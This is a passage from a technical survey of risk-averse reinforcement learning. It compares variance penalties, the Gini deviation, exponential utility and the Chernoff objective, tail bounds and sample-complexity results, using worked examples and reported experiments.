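This algorithm can get stuck in the way just described. Starting from the policy that takes the sure 0, it sets y = 0 and values the sure 10 at 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −20, so it stops. However, Xia and Yu prove that it converges to the global optimum if states and actions form convex sets of real numbers and both the next state and the reward depend linearly on the current state and action. Portfolio selection satisfies these conditions.

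They tested the algorithm on three problems, all with κ = 2:

- In a portfolio problem with three risky assets, one safe asset and four periods, five different starting values of y all led to the known global optimum. Average wealth grew from 1 to about 10, which is possible because the model lets the investor borrow and sell short without limit.
- In a queue where the agent set the service rate for four steps, the algorithm also found the global optimum every time.
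- In a ten-period inventory problem it always found the global optimum when the initial stock was between 0 and 4 units. With 5 to 10 units it sometimes stopped at a local optimum, though the scores were close to the best.

The inventory figures also show how severely a κ of 2 penalises variance. With no initial stock, the best policy earns 54.4 on average with a variance of 67.35. The standard deviation is 8.2, so a loss would be more than six standard deviations below the mean, yet the score is −80.3. An owner with this objective would rather close the shop for a sure 0. Starting with ten units in stock raises the average profit to 74.0 but lowers the score to −189.3, so the owner would prefer to start with no stock even if the ten units were free.

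### A variance penalty without a variance critic

Learning methods that work step by step usually need an extra critic for the variance or the second moment. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, remove it and derive the penalty from the agent's ordinary action values Q(s, a). They propose two versions. Random scaling measures how far each Q-value has wandered around its running average during training. The bootstrap version keeps ten extra Q-tables, each of which learns from a random half of the transitions, and measures how much they disagree. In the tabular algorithm the learning target is

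r + γ max over a′ of [ Q(s′, a′) − β σ̂(s′, a′) ]

where σ̂ is the measured variability, capped at a maximum, and β is the penalty weight.

The convergence proof requires only that σ̂ stay bounded, not that it be accurate, so the condition is easy to meet but the theorem is weak. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the result generally differs from what the true variance would give. A Q-value can fluctuate because returns are random or because the agent is still learning. In the bootstrap version, if step sizes shrink as the theorem assumes, all ten tables eventually converge to the same values and the penalty vanishes, even where returns remain random. The weight β is therefore not interchangeable with κ, and the same β produces different degrees of caution in the two versions.

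In practice, the penalty can still make the agent avoid noise. The first test was a 12 × 12 grid with a central region where rewards were noisy but had the same average as elsewhere. Q-learning with random scaling cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500, with a similar mean. In a continuous version of the grid, the actor-critic method reduced the variance by 40–50%. These tests favour the method because the agent needs little more than a detour to avoid the noise.

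The second test was about making superconducting wire. Panda and colleagues fitted a model to 58,240 sensor measurements from a production line and added noise that grew near the limits of two heater controls. The agent adjusted those controls to keep the wire's critical current, the most current it can carry without loss, high and steady. The table gives the results for random scaling, averaged over ten training runs.

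| Penalty weight β | Mean current (A) | Standard deviation of current late in the run (A) | Standard deviation of return | Average of worst 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 55.4 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 28.2 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 14.1 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 9.6 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 21.3 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

Panda and colleagues recommend β = 0.01, which cut the late variation in current by 74% and the standard deviation of the return by 63%, but lowered the mean current by 6.3%. β = 0.1 looks better in their own figures, with the same spread of returns, a steadier current and a higher mean. No other weight in the table is better than β = 1 on both mean current and spread of returns, although they describe it as worse on both than the trade-offs available at other weights. β = 1 also has the best average over the worst 10% of returns.

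They conclude that random scaling suits this task better than the bootstrap version, which reduced the standard deviation of the return by only 44%. But the two percentages are measured from different baselines, 6.78 for random scaling and 4.48 for the bootstrap, and at their best settings both versions reached a standard deviation of about 2.5. Because the two versions are the same algorithm when β = 0, the gap between the baselines suggests that differences between training runs account for much of the apparent advantage. However, the bootstrap version was less reliable at small weights, and its standard deviation rose to 5.55 at β = 0.01.

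## Penalising the variance of each reward, and the Gini deviation

The variance of the return is hard to optimise because it squares a whole sum of rewards, so the effect of one step depends on all the others. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, proposed penalising the variance of single rewards instead, which they call reward volatility. Let R be the reward at a randomly drawn step of a random run, where step t has probability (1 − γ)γ^t. The mean of R is then (1 − γ)E[G], and the agent maximises

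E[R] − κ Var(R)

### A ceiling on the variance of the return

Within any one run, (1 − γ)G is a weighted average of the rewards. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so (1 − γ)²E[G²] is at most E[R²]. Subtracting the squared mean, which is the same on both sides, gives

Var(G) ≤ Var(R)/(1 − γ)²

The gap between the two sides has a simple meaning, because the variance of R splits exactly into two parts:

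Var(R) = (1 − γ)² Var(G) + the average variance of rewards within a run

Only the first part is uncertainty about the return. If the earlier task, in which each step gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a fair coin toss, runs forever with γ = 0.99, Var(R) is 0.25 whether the coin is tossed at every step or a single toss determines every reward. The upper bound on Var(G) is therefore 2,500 either way. Var(G) reaches that bound with a single toss, but is 12.6 with a new toss at each step. A low Var(R) therefore guarantees a fairly predictable return, but a high one may mean only that rewards differ from step to step.

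### Mean-variance policy iteration

If E[R] were a fixed number y, the agent could maximise the ordinary return with r − κ(r − y)² as its reward. But E[R] depends on the policy, so this reward function changes whenever the policy does. Bisi and colleagues worked around this with a trust-region method, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, removed it with the identity from the previous section, applied to R instead of G:

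E[R] − κ Var(R) = max over y of E[ R − κ(R − y)² ]

Multiplying out the square gives a modified reward

r̂ = r − κr² + 2κyr

and a term −κy² that does not depend on the policy. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Set y to (1 − γ)E[G] for the current policy.
2. Keep y fixed and find the policy with the highest average return under r̂.

The second step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can solve it. When Xia and Yu also alternated between steps for the total return, they had to add the reward so far to the state. Here the square applies to one reward at a time, so the original state is enough. The agent can also learn from old experience, because it can store each r and recompute r̂ when y changes. Reusing old runs to estimate a return-variance gradient requires multiplying probability ratios over the whole run, which usually makes the estimate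 very noisy.

Neither step can lower the objective. For policies with adjustable parameters, Zhang and colleagues prove, under smoothness and boundedness conditions, that the objective's value converges and that some subsequence of the policies approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point can be a poor one, because the method can get stuck on a guaranteed reward of 0, as Xia and Yu's algorithm can. The proof also requires solving each step exactly, but the practical version, built on the TD3 algorithm, sets y to the average of the last 10,000 rewards and takes one gradient step at a time.

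Zhang and colleagues tested this version on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a little noise added to every action. The table gives the change relative to ordinary TD3 after a million training steps with κ = 1.

| Task | Mean return | Variance of return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% | +32% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | +285% |
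| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | +30% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | +42% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | +81% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% | −1% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | +130% |

The method clearly succeeds on Hopper, Swimmer and the double pendulum, where the variance fell by between 41% and 71% with almost no loss of mean return. The other large reductions in variance came with a loss of about half the mean return. Zhang and colleagues also score each agent by the mean minus the variance of its return, and their method scores higher than TD3 on six tasks and higher than the trust-region method on seven. But variance dominates this score. On Ant, the trust-region method improves the score by 97% while losing 85% of the mean return.

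Despite extensive tuning, the methods that penalise the variance of the return hardly learned, except for Xie and colleagues' method on Reacher. This supports using Var(R) in practice, because even an imperfect substitute is useful if the agent can optimise it but not the original.

### How a goal becomes a penalty

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, object that Var(R), the per-step reward variance used in place of the variance of the return, measures the wrong thing. If the policy, transitions and rewards are all deterministic, the return has zero variance, but Var(R) is positive unless all the rewards are equal.

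They demonstrate the problem in a maze on a 6 × 6 grid. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal pays a fixed reward and ends the run. The shortest route crosses a red square that pays −15, −1 or 13 at random, with a mean of −1. A longer route avoids the square, with ten moves at −1 followed by the goal. If the goal pays 10, the eleven rewards on this route have a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. If it pays 20, the variance is about 36.4, although the return is still certain. (These figures weight the eleven steps equally. With γ = 0.999 and zero reward after the goal, the definition of Bisi and colleagues gives 0.11 and 0.41, which is much the same growth.)

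The modified reward turns this into a practical problem. A positive reward r stays positive only if it is below 1/κ + 2y. Luo and colleagues used κ = 0.2, and an untrained agent that wanders for the full 100 steps has a y of about −0.095, so any goal reward above 4.8 becomes a penalty:

- A goal reward of 20 becomes −61. The safe route then totals about −72 and wandering about −111, so the agent still heads for the goal.
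- A goal reward of 40 becomes −282. The safe route totals about −290, and the agent does better to stay away.

In the experiments, mean-variance policy iteration found the safe route with a goal reward of 20 but failed with 40. At 40, the original objective is also higher for wandering (−0.11) than for the safe route (−0.29), so the alternation between y and the policy did not cause the failure.

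A smaller κ would have prevented the failure. At κ = 0.07 and a goal reward of 40, the safe route scores better than both wandering and crossing the red square, but the lowest value Luo and colleagues tried was 0.2. The maze is therefore weak evidence that the method cannot solve such tasks. It does show that a designer who raises a perfectly predictable reward may have to retune κ.

### When steady rewards are the aim

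For some users, variation within a run is a risk. Bisi and colleagues point out that low variance in the return may suit an investor who counts profits once a year, whereas a trading bank has to watch its positions every day. A share price can swing violently during the day and still close where it opened.

They illustrate this with a deterministic MDP in which one plan repeatedly loses 1 point and earns it back at the next step, and another does the same with 10 points. If the second plan has a slightly higher return, a return-variance penalty of any size selects it, since both returns have zero variance. A penalty on the reward variance Var(R) can select the first plan, which a trader with limited cash might well prefer because its temporary losses are smaller.

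But Var(R) is a crude measure even of this risk, because it ignores the order of the rewards, apart from the effect of discounting. Fifty losing days followed by fifty winning ones have the same variance as alternating losses and wins, though the first sequence is far more likely to bankrupt the trader. The measure suits tasks where rewards of similar size arrive at every step and a steady stream is desirable, but it is poorly suited to tasks such as a maze with one large prize.

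Bisi and colleagues ran their experiments on suitable tasks. On a version of the portfolio task used by Tamar and colleagues, penalising Var(R) gave almost the same trade-off between mean return and return variance as penalising the return variance directly, and it reduced reward volatility further. Bisi and colleagues also trained agents to trade the S&P 500 index in 50-day episodes, using daily prices from the 1980s to 2019 and charging for trades. The trust-region method achieved a better trade-off between return and volatility than ordinary learning with an exponential utility applied to each reward, which became unstable at high risk aversion.

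Panda and colleagues describe the per-step measure as "trading generality for tractability" and penalise the variance of the return instead. They argue that manufacturers prefer mean-variance objectives because these match how engineers think about process variability. In their wire-making example, however, the engineer wants a steady current capacity along the wire, which is closer to a low variance of individual rewards than to a low variance of the return.

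### Half the average gap between two runs

Luo and colleagues go back to the total return and replace its variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between two independent runs of the same policy:

D(G) = ½ E|G₁ − G₂|

The variance has the same form with a square in place of the absolute value, ½ E[(G₁ − G₂)²]. For the coin flip that pays 11 or 0, two flips differ by 11 half the time, so the Gini deviation is 2.75 and the variance 30.25. If the designer now counts rewards in tenths of a point, the mean and the Gini deviation grow tenfold and the variance a hundredfold. With the objective

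E[G] − ω D(G)

this change of units leaves the ranking of policies alone. Under a variance penalty, the designer would have to divide κ by ten to get the same behaviour.

The Gini penalty also avoids some of the stranger effects of a variance penalty. The average of two numbers minus half the gap between them is the smaller number, so at ω = 1 the objective is

E[ min(G₁, G₂) ]

the expected result of the worse of two runs. For ω between 0 and 1, it is a mixture of this and the plain mean, and extra reward can never lower it. An agent with such a weight always accepts a free chance of winning 10, which the variance-penalised agent with κ = 0.3 sometimes refused.

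The Gini deviation also helps learning. In the earlier choice between a sure 10 and a sure 0, an agent that takes the 10 with probability p now scores 10p − 10ωp(1 − p). For any ω up to 1, this score rises with p, so the gradient moves the agent towards the 10 instead of away from it. This is not guaranteed for ω above 1, and Luo and colleagues used 1.2 in the maze.

Since the two runs play symmetrical roles, the gradient is

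∇D(G) = E[ |G − G′| ∇ ln π(run) ]

where G′ is the return of another independent run. To estimate it, the agent collects a batch of runs, weights each by its average distance from the others, and uses the penalty to make outlying runs less likely. A run 100 points away from all the others gets a weight of 100, where the corresponding formula for the variance would give it 10,000. Luo and colleagues derive an equivalent gradient by a longer route, through the quantiles of the return. The method needs a whole batch for each round of updates, 10 to 50 runs in their experiments, while mean-variance policy iteration with TD3 can update after every step.

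### Tests in the maze, Lunar Lander and MuJoCo

In the maze, the Gini agent learned the safe route with goal rewards of both 20 and 40. A policy gradient that penalised return variance and used separate batches for the two factors also did well with a reward of 20. It no longer reached the goal when the reward was 40, although the safe route's return has zero variance in both cases. Luo and colleagues attribute this failure to the squared returns in its gradient estimates.

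Lunar Lander is a video-game task in which the agent earns 100 points for bringing a spacecraft to rest. Luo and colleagues added a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 90 for landing on the right half of the ground. The Gini agent earned about as much as a risk-neutral one and landed on the left more often. None of the other risk-averse methods learned a reasonable policy. The failure of mean-variance policy iteration is unsurprising, since the reward of 100 becomes −1,900 when κ = 0.2 and y is near 0.

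The MuJoCo results are more favourable to per-step variance. Luo and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the rewards in one region of three environments. The Gini agent earned more and spent less time in the noisy region than agents that penalised return variance, but mean-variance policy iteration also learned to avoid the noise in all three. In two further tasks, the noise faded as the robot moved forward, so a cautious agent had to keep moving forward, and only the Gini agent clearly did so.

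### Other measures of spread

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, report that the gradient estimate in the 2023 experiments was biased and replace it with an unbiased one. They then compare nine measures of the spread of the return, including:

- CVaR deviation, the mean minus the average of the worst fraction of returns;
- mean deviation, the average distance from the mean;
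- semi-standard deviation, the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean.

In Lunar Lander, agents using these three measures or the Gini deviation landed on the safe side more than 80% of the time, while the rate for agents using the standard deviation stayed below 60%. In the maze, the variance and its one-sided version were hard to tune under all four noise distributions, and their gradient estimates were much noisier than those of the other measures. Agents using CVaR deviation learned slightly faster than those using the Gini deviation, and CVaR deviation worked over a wider range of penalty weights.

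The Gini deviation is a good choice, but not the only one. Linear scaling can't fully explain why it works well, because the standard deviation also scales linearly and did poorly in Lunar Lander.

In HalfCheetah, all the measures except the variance and its one-sided version led to higher returns than risk-neutral training with proximal policy optimisation. The noise had a mean of zero, so avoiding it did not directly raise the average reward, and the penalty apparently helped the agent learn. These methods do not yet have a convergence proof. The researchers also modified every test environment to make cautious behaviour easy to recognise, and both risk-neutral and risk-averse learning failed in some other MuJoCo tasks with similar noise.

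## Setting the degree of caution and reading the guarantee

The methods so far assume that the degree of caution, λ or κ, has already been chosen, but a value that looks harmless can have drastic effects. With a parameter of 0.1, for instance, the agent treated a 1% chance of losing 100 points like a sure loss of 54. Designers usually start from a more concrete requirement, such as that the return fall below some level in at most 1% of runs. Exponential utility suits such requirements because the certainty equivalent limits how often returns can fall far below it.

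### From a certainty equivalent to a failure probability

Let c be the certainty equivalent of the return G, so that exp(−λc) = E[exp(−λG)]. The return is at or below c − x exactly when exp(−λG) is at least exp(−λ(c − x)). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. Therefore

P(G ≤ c − x) ≤ exp(−λc) / exp(−λ(c − x)) = exp(−λx)

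At λ = 0.1, a failure probability of 1% corresponds to x = ln(100)/0.1 ≈ 46. So a policy with a certainty equivalent of 200 returns 154 or less in at most 1% of runs. Each further 23-point drop in the return lowers the bound by a factor of ten.

The bound holds for any return distribution and any policy, even a poor one. It uses the static certainty equivalent, but the bound also holds with the nested value because that value is never higher than the static one.

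### What the mean and variance can promise

The matching result for a mean m and a standard deviation σ is Cantelli's inequality. For any a and t above zero, a return of m − a or less makes (m − G + t)² at least (a + t)². Markov's inequality then gives

P(G ≤ m − a) ≤ (σ² + t²)/(a + t)²

The right-hand side is smallest at t = σ²/a. Writing a as kσ turns it into

P(G ≤ m − kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

Cantelli's bound requires k² = 99, or about 9.95 standard deviations, to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%. For a normal distribution, 2.33 standard deviations are enough, and the exponential bound with the best λ gives 3.03. The gap widens for rarer failures. At one in a million, Cantelli's bound requires 1,000 standard deviations and the exponential bound requires 5.3.

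The table compares the two on familiar gambles. Each entry is a level of return, and the chance of ending at or below it is at most about 1%.

| Method | 100 coin flips for 11 or 0 | 1% chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 418 | −100 |
| Exponential bound, λ = 0.1 | 360 | −100.04 |
| Exponential bound, λ = 0.055 | 384 | −106 |
| Cantelli's bound | 3 | −100 |

Cantelli's bound is exact for the single rare disaster but very loose for the coin flips. It must hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, and the worst of these is a rare disaster. The exponential bound is tighter for the flips because E[exp(−λG)] reflects how thin the lower tail is.

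A designer who knows only the mean-variance score J = m − κσ² gets even less. Allowing for the least favourable variance, Cantelli's bound becomes

P(G ≤ J − x) ≤ 1/(1 + 4κx)

For small risks, a mean-variance objective with κ = 0.05 matches an exponential utility with λ = 0.1. However, the mean-variance objective guarantees a failure probability of at most 1% only when failure is defined as a return at least 495 points below the score, compared with 46 points for the exponential utility.

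Still, Cantelli's bound requires only a finite variance. In the earlier task, which gives a reward of −1 per step and ends with probability ½ after each step, the certainty equivalent is minus infinity at λ = 0.7. The return has mean −2 and variance 2, so Cantelli's bound limits the probability of a return below about −16 to at most 1%.

### Choosing lambda from a target

Since the best λ depends on the gamble, Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds* (2012), let the designer fix the failure probability δ instead. Converted from costs to returns, their Chernoff objective is

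F_δ = max over λ > 0 of [ CE_λ(G) − ln(1/δ)/λ ]

where CE_λ is the certainty equivalent at parameter λ. This is the highest floor that the exponential bound can guarantee with probability 1 − δ, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest such floor. At δ = 1 the objective is the mean return, and as δ approaches 0 it becomes the worst possible return. For a normal return it equals the mean minus √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard deviations.

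In papers from 2011 and 2012, Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced the same quantity in finance as entropic value-at-risk. It never exceeds the conditional value-at-risk at the same δ, so the floor also holds for the average of the worst fraction δ of outcomes.

For each fixed λ, finding the best policy is an ordinary exponential-utility problem. The search over λ is harder because it can have many local optima. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm first solves the risk-neutral and worst-case problems, then tries powers of ten for λ until the results come close to these two extremes. It then repeatedly splits the most promising interval. The number of problems it must solve to reach precision ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the solutions can be reused for other values of δ. In a grid world, 97 solutions covered 14 risk levels.

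In that grid world, every move had a small chance of going in any direction, so at the extreme of δ = 0 the agent treated all actions as leading to a trap and moved at random.

The larger test used a model of air travel with 124,791 state-action pairs, built from US flight records for February 2011. On a trip from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Rafael Hernández Airport in Puerto Rico, the traveller could choose a route with an expected time of 12 hours 21 minutes or one that took less than 16 hours 19 minutes with 99% probability. The first route had an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. At δ = 0.2, the agent kept the risk-neutral route but took an earlier flight to Dallas, which lengthened the connection there from 1 hour 40 minutes to almost 5 hours. Across 500 random pairs of airports, the algorithm took about ten times as long as ordinary value iteration.

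However, δ is only an upper bound on the policy's failure rate, and the actual rate can be much lower. Suppose the agent must choose between 100 coin flips and a sure 500. The flips end at or below 500 only 18% of the time, so a designer who tolerates a failure rate of 20% would want the agent to flip. But at δ = 0.2 the guaranteed floor for the flips is only 451, so the agent takes the sure 500. It flips only when δ is above 0.66. A designer with a target failure rate should therefore compute policies for several values of δ, simulate each one, and choose by the simulated failure rate, using the bound only for failures too rare to simulate.

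### Planning against a wrong model

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which Jonnalagadda and colleagues used for their critic, gives exponential utility a second meaning. If p is the distribution of runs in the agent's model and q any other distribution, then

CE_λ(G) = min over q of [ E_q[G] + KL(q‖p)/λ ]

An agent that maximises the left-hand side thus plans for the worst case against an imaginary opponent. The opponent may change the probabilities to lower the average return, but it incurs a penalty of 1/λ points per unit of KL divergence (relative entropy). A higher λ reduces this penalty.

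The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each run by exp(−λG) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With a 1% chance of losing 100 points and λ = 0.1, this raises the probability of the loss to 99.6%. The average under q is then about −99.6, and adding the penalty of 45.6 gives −54, as before.

Rearranging the equation gives a guarantee for a wrong model. If q is the true distribution, then

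E_q[G] ≥ CE_λ(G) − KL(q‖p)/λ

For 100 coin flips with λ = 0.1, the certainty equivalent is 406. If the coin actually pays 11 only 40% of the time, the relative entropy is 0.02 per flip and 2 in total, which lowers the guarantee by 20 points to 386. The true average is 440, which is still above the guarantee. Small model errors at every step add up over a long run and can use up the whole margin.

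The Chernoff objective can be read similarly, but with a fixed limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty. F_δ is the lowest average return under any q with KL(q‖p) of at most ln(1/δ). Making an event of probability P certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/P), so at δ = 1% the opponent can make any event certain if its probability under the model is at least 1%.

The robustness guarantee is vacuous if something can happen that has zero probability in the model, because the relative entropy is then infinite. If the model contains no lethal levers, no value of λ protects the agent from them. In the extreme case of a deterministic simulator, each policy has only one possible run, so the opponent cannot change anything and the agent behaves exactly like a risk-neutral one. To benefit from a high λ, the designer has to include the possible failures in the model, even if only with small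 probabilities.

### Gambles that the agent refuses at any price

Offer the agent an even chance of winning W or losing L, with a sure 0 as the alternative. It refuses if

½ exp(λL) + ½ exp(−λW) > 1

The agent refuses every even gamble with a possible loss L of ln 2/λ or more, however large the finite prize W, because exp(λL) is then at least 2. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 6.93 points, so the agent turns down a coin flip that would win it a million points or lose it 7.

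For a loss with probability p, the most the agent will risk is ln(1/p)/λ, however large the prize. At p = 1% and λ = 0.1, this limit is 46 points, the same distance as in the tail bound. The bound guarantees that if the agent values a gamble at 0 or more, it has at most a 1% chance of losing 46 points or more. This guarantee holds only because the agent refuses every gamble that would break it. The designer cannot tune this 1% margin separately from the largest loss the agent will risk on a coin flip, because λ sets both. The margin is about 6.6 times that loss for every λ.

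Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that the problem extends well beyond exponential utility. Suppose someone maximises expected utility with a concave utility function and, at every level of wealth, turns down a 50-50 bet to win 110 or lose 100. That person must also turn down any 50-50 bet that could lose 1,000, however much it could win.

The proof bounds the slope of the utility. Refusing the small gamble means that the next 110 points add no more utility than the last 100 did, so the slope must fall to at most 10/11 of its value over a range of 210 points. If the agent refuses the gamble at every level of wealth, the slope shrinks geometrically as wealth rises. Even an unlimited prize then adds only a finite amount of utility, and a large enough loss outweighs it.

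An agent with exponential utility always meets Rabin's condition, because past reward does not affect its choices. It refuses the small gamble once λ reaches about 0.0009, and it then also refuses any even gamble that risks losing more than about 760 points, however large the possible gain. The theorem does not apply to the logarithmic agent, because that agent refuses the small gamble only while it has less than 1,100 points.

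The other objectives don't solve the problem. Under the Chernoff objective with δ of ½ or less, the opponent can make the losing side of a coin flip certain, so the agent refuses any single 50/50 gamble that includes a possible loss. Under a variance penalty, raising the prize beyond a certain point makes the gamble less attractive.

Tuning λ on small gambles is therefore a mistake. An agent tuned to be visibly cautious about every minor risk will turn down excellent opportunities with larger stakes. It is safer to start with the largest loss L that the agent should risk on a coin flip for a very large prize, and keep λ below ln 2/L. If the resulting 1% margin is too wide, no λ gives both properties, and the designer may need a separate constraint on the failure.

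The agent's caution depends on the units of reward as much as on λ. The delivery robot from the introduction earns 100 points per delivery, so at λ = 0.1 it refuses any coin flip that could lose it 7% of a delivery's reward. If the designer counts a delivery as 1 point and leaves λ alone, the limit becomes almost seven deliveries. Training code that rescales rewards changes the agent's caution in the same way unless it also adjusts λ. The Chernoff objective avoids this problem because multiplying all rewards by ten divides the best λ by ten and multiplies every floor by ten.

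Discounting has a similar effect within a run. At γ = 0.9, the static limit of 6.93 points applies to immediate losses. At step 20, the possible loss can reach 57 points before the agent refuses the gamble regardless of the prize.

### The exponential price of learning

So far the agent has known its model. If it has to learn the model, it needs more data the more cautious it is, because rare failures have a large effect on its objective. A failure that loses B points starts to matter when its probability is around exp(−λB), and the agent needs about exp(λB) runs to see it once. For λB = 10, that is about 22,000 runs.

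Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, gave the first regret bounds for exponential utility. They measured the regret in certainty equivalents. In runs of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no simulator, the regret of their Q-learning algorithm after T steps is at most about

(exp(3λH²) − 1)/(λH²) · √(H⁴SAT)

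where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. They also proved that every algorithm has a regret of at least about

(exp(λH/2) − 1)/λ · √(T log T)

in the worst case, so some exponential cost is unavoidable. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) later found a mistake in the second proof. The corrected bound has the number of runs in place of the number of steps T, but keeps the exponential factor.

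The upper bound was far too pessimistic. With λ = 0.1 and H = 50, its leading factor has more than 300 digits. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, traced the excess to the way errors pass from one step to the next. The earlier analysis followed errors in the values themselves and allowed each step to multiply them by exp(λH), which over H steps gives exp(λH²). Following errors in the exponentials of the values instead limits the growth to a factor of exp(λ) per step. The new algorithms also use smaller exploration bonuses towards the end of a run, when less reward is at stake. For K runs, the regret of the better one is at most about

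(exp(λH) − 1)/(λH) · √(H³SAK)

The first factor is now 29 at λ = 0.1 and 1.3 at λ = 0.01. Since no run can lose more than H points, the bound is informative only when it is below KH. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below KH after about 50,000 runs for a risk-neutral agent and 43 million at λ = 0.1.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, asked instead how many runs an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best. For small ε, their upper and lower bounds both grow with

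exp(λG_max)

where G_max is the largest total reward that a run can produce. In their hardest examples for a risk-averse agent, failures have a probability of about exp(−λH), and the agent must detect that one action fails slightly less often than the others. G_max can be much smaller than H. If a run of 50 steps pays a single reward of 1 at the end, the factor at λ = 0.1 is 1.1, whereas a reward of up to 1 at every step makes it 148.

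Learning can also be easier if the best action is better than the others by a clear margin. *Cascaded Gaps* (2022) proved bounds that depend on these margins and are exponentially smaller than earlier ones in some settings.

For the nested discounted objective, Mortensen and Talebi proved in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) that an agent with access to a simulator needs at least about

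SA exp(θ/(1 − γ)) / (ε²θ²)

samples in the worst case, where θ is the parameter inside the nested equation. Their own algorithm came with a guarantee that had twice this exponent. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more carefully and removed the extra factor. At γ = 0.99 and θ = 0.1, this cuts the guaranteed number of samples by a factor of about 22,000. For learning the values, a gap of 1/(1 − γ)² remains between the upper and lower bounds, which is 10,000 in this example.

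The lower bound also shows how sharply the number of samples needed can rise with caution. A risk-neutral agent needs about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound at γ = 0.99 is about twice this number when θ = 0.1 and 12,000 times this number when θ = 0.2. These are worst cases, and an agent in an ordinary environment may need far less data. Still, a designer who doubles θ should not expect the same amount of data to be enough.

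### Objectives that no amount of data can teach

Some cautious objectives are impossible to learn reliably. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, studied a family of risk measures of the form

ρ(X) = max over η of [ η + E[u(X − η)] ]

where u is concave and never decreases. One can read η as a sure amount that the agent takes out of an uncertain return X in advance, while u measures the value of what is left. An exponential u gives the exponential-utility certainty equivalent, and other choices give CVaR, the worst case and a form of mean-variance.

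They prove that an agent with a simulator can learn the nested version of such an objective from a finite number of samples if u is finite everywhere. If u is minus infinity for some losses, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy in every MDP, however many samples it draws. (The only exceptions are utilities for which ρ is just the mean.)

The worst-case objective is the simplest example. Suppose an action leads to a bad state with probability q. The worst case is the same for q = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻³⁰, but much better for q = 0. No finite sample can reliably distinguish q = 10⁻³⁰ from q = 0. The utility u(t) = ln(1 + t) has the same problem, because it falls to minus infinity at t = −1. Mortensen and Talebi add that the result extends to static objectives.

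The table gives the number of samples known to be enough to find a policy within ε of the best under the nested objective, ignoring logarithmic factors. For CVaR, τ is the fraction of worst outcomes that it averages.

| Objective | Utility u(t) | Sufficient samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | (1 − exp(−θt))/θ | SA · min(S, 1/(1 − γ)²) · exp(θ/(1 − γ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²θ²) |
| CVaR | t/τ below 0, otherwise 0 | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴τ²) |
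| Mean-variance form | t − t²/2 up to t = 1, then ½ | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁸) |
| Worst case | −∞ below 0, otherwise 0 | no finite number |

CVaR and the mean-variance form avoid the exponential factor because their utilities fall more slowly for large losses. This is an advantage over long horizons, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁸ is still large, at 10¹⁶ when γ = 0.99.

### What the guarantee covers

All the tail bounds above assume the correct certainty equivalent c. With only 20 samples of the gamble with a 1% chance of losing 100, the estimate of c is usually 0, and at λ = 0.1 the bound appears to guarantee at most a 1% chance of losing 46 or more. In fact, the 1% level is a loss of 100. A designer who learns c from data should subtract a margin for estimation error before applying the bound, and the sample-complexity results show how much data a small margin can require.

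Even with the right c, the bound covers only the finished policy in the modelled environment. It does not limit harm during training, and neither do the regret bounds, since Fei and colleagues make their agents explore by assigning optimistic values to untried actions. Moldovan's thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly presents the Chernoff objective and a method for safe exploration in separate chapters.

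## How one cautious value fails over many steps

A certainty equivalent or a mean-variance score reduces a whole run to one number. Over many steps, an agent that optimises this number can choose a plan it later abandons, discard reward, or accept almost certain ruin if the reward is high enough. These failures can occur even when the agent knows its MDP perfectly and optimises without error, so better learning does not prevent them.

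### A coin flip that stays eleven steps away

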